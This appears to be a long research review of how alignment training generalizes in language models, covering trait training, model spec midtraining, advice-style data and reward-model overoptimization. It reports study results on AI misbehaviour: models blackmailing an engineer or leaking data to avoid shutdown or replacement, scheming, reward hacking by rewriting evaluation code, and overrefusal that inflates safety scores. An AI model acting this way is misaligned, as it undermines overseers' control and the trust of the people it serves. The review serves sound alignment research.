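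These results fit the idea of a shared trait, but they are weak evidence for it. The main component explains less than 30% of the variance. All 13 models also come from OpenAI, which built them with overlapping methods. If OpenAI reduced deception and flattery through separate efforts between one generation and the next, the two scores would improve together even without a shared trait. The stated conclusion covers only these models.

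Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine providers in 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on others. The main exception was self-preservation, where high scorers tended to be less aligned overall. But companies differ in how hard they work on safety, and a company that works hard on one problem probably works hard on several, so comparing finished models can't show whether training one trait changes another.

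### OpenAI's experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained models on good traits directly. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve domains. The traits include truthfulness, willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A few are closer to ordinary usefulness, such as giving short answers with a lot of practical value. The domains range from health and law to creative writing and games.

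A language model combined a trait with a domain to write a realistic conversation in which neither blanket refusal nor generic helpfulness would be enough. In one example, a user has 50 minutes before a VIP warehouse tour, and the director wants the robots' status lights to look brighter. That would take a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are mid-job. The grading criteria favor the lowest-risk way to get the effect. An answer that does update firmware should do so on only a few robots on their chargers and state when to abort. The reward therefore came from rubrics, not from a reward model learned from comparisons.

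The researchers trained two copies of the same starting model with equal amounts of computing. They trained the baseline on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other copy, they replaced 5% of that data with trait conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

A model can be expected to improve on the traits it was trained on, so the researchers looked for wider effects using 53 tests built independently of the trait data, with different formats and grading methods. They also trained more models, changing either the content of the 5% or the reward for it. In the table below, a "significant" difference is one that remained statistically significant after a correction for running many tests at once.

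| What made up the 5% | What the reward favored | Outside tests | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Good traits | 53 of all kinds | 44 improved, and 30 of the gains were significant; 3 significant declines |
| Health only | Good traits | 19 outside health | 17 improved, and 14 of the gains were significant; 1 significant decline |
| No health or science | Good traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from all twelve domains |
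| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant gains |

In the main run, scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53 tests, including those that got worse. In one example, a user wanted a better classifier and mentioned that the tests only required a high accuracy score. The baseline suggested rewriting the evaluation code to return a constant value, while the trait-trained model suggested training a real classifier and computing the score from its predictions.

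### Training on health alone

The health-only run is the best evidence for transfer between domains. The two models' training data differed only in the 5%, and none of the 19 tests were about health. The average gain was 11.3 points. The largest gain the researchers single out was on impossible coding tasks, where the baseline scored 0.136 and the health-trained model 0.400, with a higher score meaning less cheating. A score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the overall result surprised them at first, although it mirrors an earlier finding that training on bad health advice makes a model misbehave in other areas.

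The coding result needs some caution, because how much the cheating fell seems to depend on how one counts it. In a different analysis, the researchers measured how often the model trained on all twelve domains misbehaved on impossible coding tasks. The two rates were nearly the same, at 49.7% and 47.3%, yet that model had scored much better than the baseline on the coding test itself.

The run without health or science data tested transfer in the opposite direction, and the model still improved on medical questions graded with physician-written criteria. The model was already familiar with health, since OpenAI uses health data throughout its training, but the extra 5% included no reward for good traits in health conversations.

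Capability improved as well. The model trained on all twelve domains solved 30.5% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. It also gained 4.7 points on a test of graduate-level science. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment training didn't reduce capability. The improvement also makes the alignment gains a little harder to interpret, because a more capable model may do better on some alignment tests for reasons unrelated to its character.

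### Rewarding the same conversations for helpfulness

To test whether the trait conversations helped simply by exposing the model to difficult situations, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven of them.

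This follows from the persona argument. In the citation example, an honest character and a flatterer would both try to help the user. If both are equally likely to write the rewarded answer, rewarding it doesn't change the odds of one character relative to the other. To change those odds, training has to reward answers that good and bad characters would give at different rates.

The result also matters for the argument about brittleness because what the reward favored made a large difference, at least at this level of optimization. All of these models went through reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute, and two of them trained on the same prompts, but only the model rewarded for good traits improved.

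Some of the difference between the two runs could come from the amount of detail in the feedback rather than from its moral content. The grader's trait criteria specified in detail what a good answer to each conversation should contain, such as retracting a particular claim about Crohn's disease. A generic reward for helpfulness probably gave the model less to learn from. A run with equally detailed criteria for something neutral, such as clear writing, would help separate the effect of detail from that of moral content.

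### Refusals

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. The largest increase, from 7% to 40%, came on a test of how a model handles users who have come to depend on it emotionally.

They reply that refusing is sometimes the right response on such tests, and that the gains remain when refusals are excluded. On prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

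Seven of the 20 tests behind that average measure traits the model was trained on, which makes the average less impressive than it looks. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven tests and 0.061 on the other 13. On a test of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, the baseline misbehaved in 68.0% of cases and the trait-trained model in 39.4%. But where neither model refused, their scores were almost identical, at 0.549 and 0.551, so refusals may explain most of the improvement on that test. This comparison could be somewhat unfair to the trait-trained model, though, because leaving out refused prompts may exclude many of the hardest ones.

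Refusals account for only part of the improvement, because on the impossible coding tasks the trait-trained model refused less often than the baseline and still scored better.

### Tests that resemble the training

The outside tests may depend on the same traits as the training data, even where the subject matter differs. One of the fifteen traits is pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make a task legitimate, which is close to a definition of not reward hacking. A coding test for reward hacking can therefore be in a new domain and still measure a trait that was in the training data.

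Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis. If a few broad traits lie behind most good behavior, training those traits should improve results on many different tests. This is a fair answer about transfer between domains, but it leaves open whether training some traits would improve others the developer hadn't thought to include.

Research on misbehavior suggests that this kind of transfer may weaken as prompts become less similar to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared test prompts with the prompts used to train models on bad behavior, measuring their similarity by the original model's internal activity. In all twelve settings, the trained models tended to misbehave less on prompts further from the training data. If good traits spread in the same way, training on health conversations would help most with prompts that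 the model already represents similarly, and less with unfamiliar ones.

A related worry is that the model learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real traffic on OpenAI's products, processed to protect users' privacy. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, which is evidence that the improvement isn't confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, while the average on the other 37 must have been about 11.5. Everyday conversations may give a model fewer chances to behave badly, so there is less to improve. Or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, which Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out.

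They also checked whether the model had become better at hiding bad behavior. A second model read its reasoning and tried to spot the cases where it misbehaved. On all three tests, this monitor did at least as well with the trait-trained model as with the baseline.

### Spreading the wrong trait

The persona argument applies equally to bad traits. If raters reward flattery, the model may learn that the Assistant is a flatterer and take on other faults that flatterers have. A small reward error in one area could therefore change the model's behavior in areas where the reward had no errors.

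Marks and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt, the hidden instructions for a conversation, confidential. The model could tell users that it doesn't know of any such prompt, or that it can't share it. Both answers keep the secret, so a reward based only on confidentiality would score them equally. But the first answer is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

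Training a model on good behavior can also lead it to repeat that behavior in contexts where it is wrong. For example, a model that learns to share a patient's history with their doctor might also share it with their employer, which would be a serious breach of privacy. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested the models in another context where the same behavior was wrong. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterward. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

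This is a problem for a simple version of the persona argument. If a model learns what sort of person would give the answers it is trained on, it should learn to act like a sensible person who adapts to the context, since every example was appropriate. The models instead seem to have learned the behavior without learning when to use it. The OpenAI conversations may have avoided this by covering many domains and presenting competing values, so that no single habit worked everywhere. That wouldn't explain the health-only result, though, unless health conversations are varied enough on their own.

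Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that making a persona too permanent risks "lock-in" of undesirable personas, and they don't offer their fifteen traits as a final list of the values an AI should have.

### The amount of optimization

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that different kinds of training may fix a persona more or less firmly. Pretraining might teach it, a few steps of SFT might bring it out only superficially, and reinforcement learning might entrench it. They found that the trait-trained model was more resistant to hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning. If they are right, training harder on good conduct would make that conduct more robust.

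Their main experiment didn't test this directly, because it changed what the reward favored but kept the amount of compute the same. Trait conversations were always 5% of the data, and no run applied the same trait reward with more or less optimization. Doubling the training could have strengthened the traits further, but it could also have taught the model to exploit the grading criteria, perhaps by expressing unfounded doubts because graders liked to see uncertainty. Distinguishing these effects would require a series of runs with the same criteria and increasing amounts of optimization, evaluated with tests that don't reward that kind of exploitation.

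## The view that what the data teach matters more than how hard they are fitted

A third group of researchers thinks developers should worry less about how hard they train a model and more about what its examples can teach, because a set of good examples usually fits several rules and the model may learn the wrong one. As these researchers would expect, changing what the reward favored in OpenAI's runs made a large difference even though the amount of training stayed the same.

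In the experiments behind this view, "tight fitting" means either training on more data or training on examples that closely resemble the test. Robustness means behaving well in unfamiliar settings, especially when a model trained on conversations starts to use tools. Most of the evidence comes from SFT on demonstrations, so it doesn't bear on overoptimization, but demonstrations may still account for much of a finished chatbot's behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together, and a smaller part to reinforcement learning, though the team warns against assuming the same of other models.

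### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand conversations in which it answers honestly and the user could have checked every answer. The rule "be honest" fits these examples, but so does "be honest when the user could find out". If both rules give the honest answer 99% of the time, each has a loss of 0.01 per example, and nothing in the data would lead training to one rule over the other. As in the citation example, more of the same data would not change this. Researchers call this problem underspecification.

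A few examples of a different kind would distinguish the two rules. Suppose ten of the thousand conversations concern something the user could never check, and the second rule gives the honest answer in 10% of those cases. Its loss on each of the ten is then 2.3, so its total loss rises from about 10 to about 33, while the total for "be honest" stays at 10.

Training intensity still matters, because a long run over the same data gives a model more opportunity to fit the examples by memorizing individual answers. But a closer fit to the same examples doesn't by itself show which rule the model has learned.

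Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. For one trait, "appropriate agency", the team's examples had the model ask for clarification when a user's question left out something important. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the dataset did too little to separate asking when the question is unclear from always asking. Before training on a new dataset, the team now has a language model search it for patterns that recur too often.

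### Identical cheese preferences, different values

If demonstrations fit more than one rule, a developer could try stating the intended rule first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and training on conversations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's written description of how it should behave.

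In their first experiment, Li and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Cream cheese is usually cheaper than Brie and more American, so the preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. They then wrote two model specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

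The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data covered none of these subjects.

To find out how much of this came from the documents alone, Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese conversations. These models shifted less toward the value in their documents. So the cheese conversations strengthened whichever value the documents attached to them, although the conversations on their own favored neither value.

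The two models were fine-tuned on identical data, so that data alone can't explain why they ended up with different values. But the case was favorable, because the documents stated the value outright and linked it to the same cheeses, and a language model is unlikely to have strong prior commitments about cheese. A developer who wants honesty may be working against habits from pretraining and later rewards that favor something else. The cheese experiment shows that content can decide the outcome, but because it kept the intensity of fine-tuning fixed, it can't show how the effect of content compares with the effect of training harder.

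A model can learn different things from identical examples even without such documents. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models on the same data under different system prompts. One dataset taught a model to mention goblins in every answer, and another taught it to exploit flaws in its rewards. The behavior tended to spread less to other system prompts when the training prompt evoked a persona further from the model's default. The system prompt therefore affected whether the model learned a general habit or one tied to a particular role.

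### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues then studied a more serious problem using a set of honeypot evaluations, in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

Li and colleagues wrote a model spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the argument that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The researchers trained models first on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it, each with one question and one answer. For comparison, they trained other models on conversations alone, including a version in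 which the assistant wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Misalignment at the start | After conversations with reasoning only | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents greatly reduced misbehavior in the first model. In the second, conversations with reasoning had already removed most of the misbehavior, so there was less left for the documents to remove. In both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning.

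Li and colleagues describe the tests as off-distribution because they involve long tasks with tools, an opportunity that the model has to discover, and a real downside to behaving well. The training conversations had none of these features. But the training was much closer to the tests in subject than in format, since it dealt with self-preservation and goal protection, the motives that the tests are meant to provoke. The experiment is good evidence that a lesson can carry over from text and short conversations to actions, but weaker evidence that teaching one moral subject improves conduct in another.

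A second rule, to display the described traits because the developer wants to see them, could also fit both the documents and the conversations. In the discussion below the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a commenter argued that developers should teach the spec before a model has any concept of itself, so that it doesn't just play along. A member of the team replied that the method does this by default. For the email tests, however, the team started from models that already had instruction training, because they wanted to know whether the method would help production models. Low misalignment on the tests doesn't show whether a model accepts the reasons in the spec or is playing along.

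### More conversations also helped

Li and colleagues varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models that had trained on the documents did better at every number of conversations. When the conversations didn't include reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer of them after document training to reach the same result, so roughly 1,300 conversations did about as well as 80,000 without the documents. The reduction was about 40 times on Qwen2.5-32B, and about 10 times on Qwen3-32B when the conversations included reasoning. These figures don't count the documents themselves.

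However, the models trained only on conversations also improved with more data. On Qwen3-32B, the version with written reasoning eventually caught up, and misalignment approached zero with or without the documents, so the evaluation became too easy to show whether any difference remained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the documents might disappear with a lot of training on reasoning. They ran this comparison with only one random seed, so small differences between neighboring sizes don't mean much.

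The result counts against the view that only content matters, because the baseline caught up when it had more data. It counts less against the underspecification argument, since a larger set of varied conversations is more likely to include some that separate the rules. The scaling run also didn't test repetition.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Developers disagree about how to write a model spec. Some prefer explicit rules, which leave less room for interpretation. Others prefer to explain the values behind the rules, hoping that a model will generalize correctly to cases no rule covers. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specs around the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The two expanded specs were the same length, and the training data for all three had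 the same number of tokens.

Both expanded specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Reasons worked better than subrules against a failure that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

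This comparison is a fairer test of content than the one between models with and without document training, because it holds the number of tokens constant. If underspecification is the problem, adding subrules and adding reasons should both help. A subrule excludes some wrong interpretations directly, and a reason excludes any that would defeat the rule's purpose, including some that the writer of the spec never thought of. But the evidence that reasons help more than subrules comes mainly from one failure on two related models, and on Qwen3-32B the difference was only two percentage points.

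### Training on scenarios close to the test

Anthropic studied the same problem because, in up to 96% of runs of one test scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models had been RLHF on ordinary chat without tools. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, describes a scaled-down run of this training on a smaller model, in which misalignment on blackmail and similar scenarios fell only slightly and leveled off early. Of Anthropic's experiments, this comes closest to testing whether more of the usual preference training would have been enough, and it apparently wouldn't have been.

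The full study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the chat data left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

They first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. They sampled responses from the model, used another model to remove those in which the AI misbehaved, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest (30 million tokens). The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22%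 to 15%.

Part of the explanation may be that the model learned very little from these responses. If it already behaved well in 78% of the training scenarios, removing the other 22% makes each remaining response at most 1 / 0.78, or 1.28, times as likely as before. That is a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, spread over transcripts that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Most of each transcript was text the model would have written anyway.

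Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations. It had been fitted to comparisons of chat answers but was used here to score an agent with a secret and a motive, and reward models are unreliable on such unfamiliar answers.

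Better responses made a much larger difference. When sampling them, the researchers added instructions such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The AI in the resulting transcripts also declined to misbehave, but it spent more effort explaining its obligations. In one, it noted that altering performance data would be falsification, acknowledged that the metric was unfair, and planned to object through proper channels. Training on such responses reduced misalignment to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

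Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode for this data, so the explanations were part of the visible response. The results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the advantage of the better responses didn't come simply from there being more of them.

They also mention that misalignment fell further when a "ruthless" instruction, which tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, was placed before well-behaved responses during training. This fits the underspecification argument, because ordinary examples of good behavior are consistent with the rule "behave well unless someone tells you to win at any cost", while examples of good behavior under the ruthless instruction contradict it.

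### Advice for people facing dilemmas

When a model is trained on scenarios this close to the test, a good score might mean only that it has learned to handle that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act without human approval more often. The existing limit was set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Claude declines to choose a new threshold because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests several ways to respond faster without giving up oversight, such as automating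 only the defensive measures that are easy to reverse.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment to about 1%, the same reduction that had taken 85 million tokens of the near-test scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated audit, in which another model probes for many kinds of bad behavior. Training on the near-test scenarios hadn't improved the audit results.

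Claude drafted and revised each dilemma, then wrote a response using temporary instructions. Finally, it rewrote the response while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The researchers repeated the process without some of these steps to find out which ones mattered.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Misalignment on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
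| Near-test scenarios, bad responses removed | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the dilemmas | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | 19% |
| Advice, full process, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Revising the dilemmas made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewrite of the responses removed nearly all the benefit. The users' problems were of the same kind either way, so the quality of the response mattered far more than the setting.

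### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the models after it

Anthropic used the near-test scenarios when it trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in two of about 52,000 test prompts from the blackmail scenarios and similar ones.

Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in situations very different from its training, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the company never trained that model on anything resembling a honeypot. Anthropic instead used data in which users face the tempting choice, and Opus 4.5 did as well on the blackmail tests as Sonnet 4.5.

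We would expect this if the near-test scenarios had taught Sonnet 4.5 a narrow rule and the advice had taught Opus 4.5 a broader one. But the two models aren't a controlled comparison. Opus is larger, and Anthropic also improved its other training data, reinforcement learning environments and rewards between the two releases. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence, because there the researchers changed only the added dataset. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, still took unauthorized actions in newly designed scenarios.

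### Tools that nobody used

Anthropic also tested whether varying the training situations would help in reinforcement learning. Its usual environments for teaching a model to avoid harm covered many topics but looked alike. A user asked for something harmful, or tried to trick the model into it, usually with no system prompt or a short one. Kutasov and colleagues made new versions that kept the user's message but added descriptions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

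When they mixed these versions into the training, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, a gain they call small but significant. If none of the safety training mentions tools, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when there are no tools" fit the data equally well. Adding unused tools gives the model examples that only the first rule fits. That would also explain why chat-based RLHF had been good enough for chatbots but failed for agents.

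The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable, which would make the requests harder to judge as well as more varied.

### Quality, distance and variety

The experiments don't establish that training works better when it looks less like the test, because the advice data and the near-test data also differed in quality. Claude rewrote every response in the advice data against the constitution, while the near-test responses had only the temporary instructions. Without the rewrite, the advice data did slightly worse than the plain near-test data, with 19% misalignment against 15%. With careful responses, both kinds of data brought misalignment down to about 1%. The advice data needed far fewer tokens to reach that level, but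 the better responses alone could explain that.

The result on the broader audit is harder to attribute to quality alone, and variety is another possible cause. The advice drew on many parts of the constitution, while the near-test scenarios all shared one structure. In a fairer comparison, the near-test responses would be rewritten in the same way and would cover an equally wide range of principles.

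It is also unclear how different the advice is from the test honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the advice off-distribution because the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. But both concern someone who could reach a goal by breaking a rule, and a model may represent them similarly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured distance by the model's internal activity, and the advice might be fairly close to the honeypots by that measure.

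In Anthropic's document training, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on text about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This material seems more distant from the test, as none of it was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with documents about self-preservation, probably using a much smaller corpus, as Anthropic built up to over 300 million tokens of its documents and saw improvement throughout. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that addressing the relevant subject directly helps. The gains lasted through a round of reinforcement learning, which a later section examines.

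### Results outside Anthropic

Both main studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship program, and they share several researchers. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented. Google DeepMind's interpretability team provided the main outside check by adapting both methods for Gemini 3 Flash.

The team trained the model on advice-style conversations and tested it in four settings that differed from the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. Another put the model under strong pressure to meet performance targets by violating constraints. The others were the email-agent test and a series of five-turn conversations in which an auditor kept changing tactics to get the model to break its principles. The training helped in all four settings, with improvements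 ranging from mild to significant.

Document training helped in most of the settings, but it was much harder to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often found that the model had lost other abilities. Early versions of the model could name the traits in the documents without reliably showing them in conversation, so a model can learn what a spec contains before it learns to act on it. Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behavior, since models that recalled Anthropic's constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. Their models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", which suggests that they hadn't fully identified with the character in the documents.

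The Google DeepMind team also tried preference pairs. For each prompt, it used the good response as the chosen answer and generated the rejected one by leaving the trait out of the model's instructions. Standard DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the chosen ones more likely. A variant that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable. In this small, informal comparison, it made little difference whether the model was trained to imitate the good responses or to prefer them, which agrees with the rest of the evidence.

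### How much "how hard" has been tested

None of these experiments compares content with every form of tight fitting. The researchers varied the number of examples and how closely they resembled the test. They didn't vary the number of passes over a fixed dataset, or optimize harder against a fixed reward and measure the effect on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it. Training on good examples first might affect how a policy responds to a flawed reward, but the reward would still be flawed.

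Where researchers varied the amount of data, more usually helped. Adding examples that resembled the test and included ethical reasoning reduced misalignment from 3% to 1%, and more conversations let one of Li and colleagues' baselines match the models trained on documents. The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the view. A small amount of training on good examples can be effective where a large amount on poor ones is not, but a developer with good examples still benefits from having more of them.

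### Finding out what the data teach

A developer who accepts this view still needs a way to know what a dataset will teach, and the dataset's label may be a poor guide. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with preference data in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and, for each of 49 of them, collected 4,000 preference pairs in which one answer followed the value much more clearly than the other. They then trained four base models with DPO on each value separately, and ran parallel experiments with SFT.

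Next, they measured how training on one value changed a model's behavior on the others, using scenarios in which two values conflict. They scored an improvement as the fraction of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. If a model followed a value 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward, the score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best predictors compared the model's internal activity on answers that followed or violated each value, and reached 0.45. Such measures give a pair of values the same score whichever one is trained on, but the real effects could differ by direction, so even a perfect measure of this kind could have reached only about 0.89.

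Equal numbers of these preference pairs, fitted by the same method, changed different sets of other values depending on their content. This is evidence that content matters in preference tuning as well as in training on demonstrations. It also makes the advice to choose good data harder to follow, because developers can predict almost nothing from a value's name about which other values will change with it. The internal measures are better predictors, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the ranking of effects, so developers would still have to train and test the model to find out most of what it had learned.

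## How far a reward model can be pushed before quality falls

The theory of proxies gives reasons to expect quality to fall under strong optimization, but it doesn't establish how soon the fall begins or how steep it is. Researchers measure both by optimizing a policy against a reward model in stages and having a better judge score the answers at each stage. In most of these experiments, "tight fitting" means optimizing the policy strongly against the reward model. Some also vary how well the reward model fits its data, or how many times training repeats the same comparisons.

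### A large model in place of human raters

Tracing such a curve takes far more ratings than researchers can afford to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

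Unlike real preference labels, the labels here contain no random mistakes, and the gold score is defined as true quality. Any decline in the gold score must therefore come from the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model.

### Two curves that rise and fall

As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and found that two simple formulas fit the results:

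best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *b* measures how quickly further optimization reverses the gains. Gao and colleagues link both to kinds of Goodhart's law. They think ordinary noise makes *a* smaller than the proxy's slope, and that *b* comes mostly from extremal Goodhart.

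Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

and the gold score there is a² / (4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

log d = a/b − 1

and the gold score there is b·d.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about the best of 1,400 answers. All of the gain disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gold score then peaks at about 1.8 when log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The gain disappears at about 148 nats. A developer could train that long by accident, because reinforcement learning has no comparable sampling limit.

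Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they don't expect it to hold for very small changes to the policy.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies could be optimized further before gold scores fell, and they reached higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same as proxy size increased, and only b fell. Because b appears in the exponent of the peak's location, a small change in b can move the peak a lot. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

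More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. To test whether these proxies had just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues trained some for four passes over the same data. This didn't change the gold score after optimization, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

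The test losses are consistent with this. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655. This is good evidence that repetition can't replace new data, but weaker evidence that repetition is harmless, because the test covered only 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons and the labels had no mistakes for the proxy to memorize.

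At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one but no better gold scores, so the penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which affected quality much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore didn't overoptimize more in this comparison. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and newer results are mixed.

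### The same pattern in DPO

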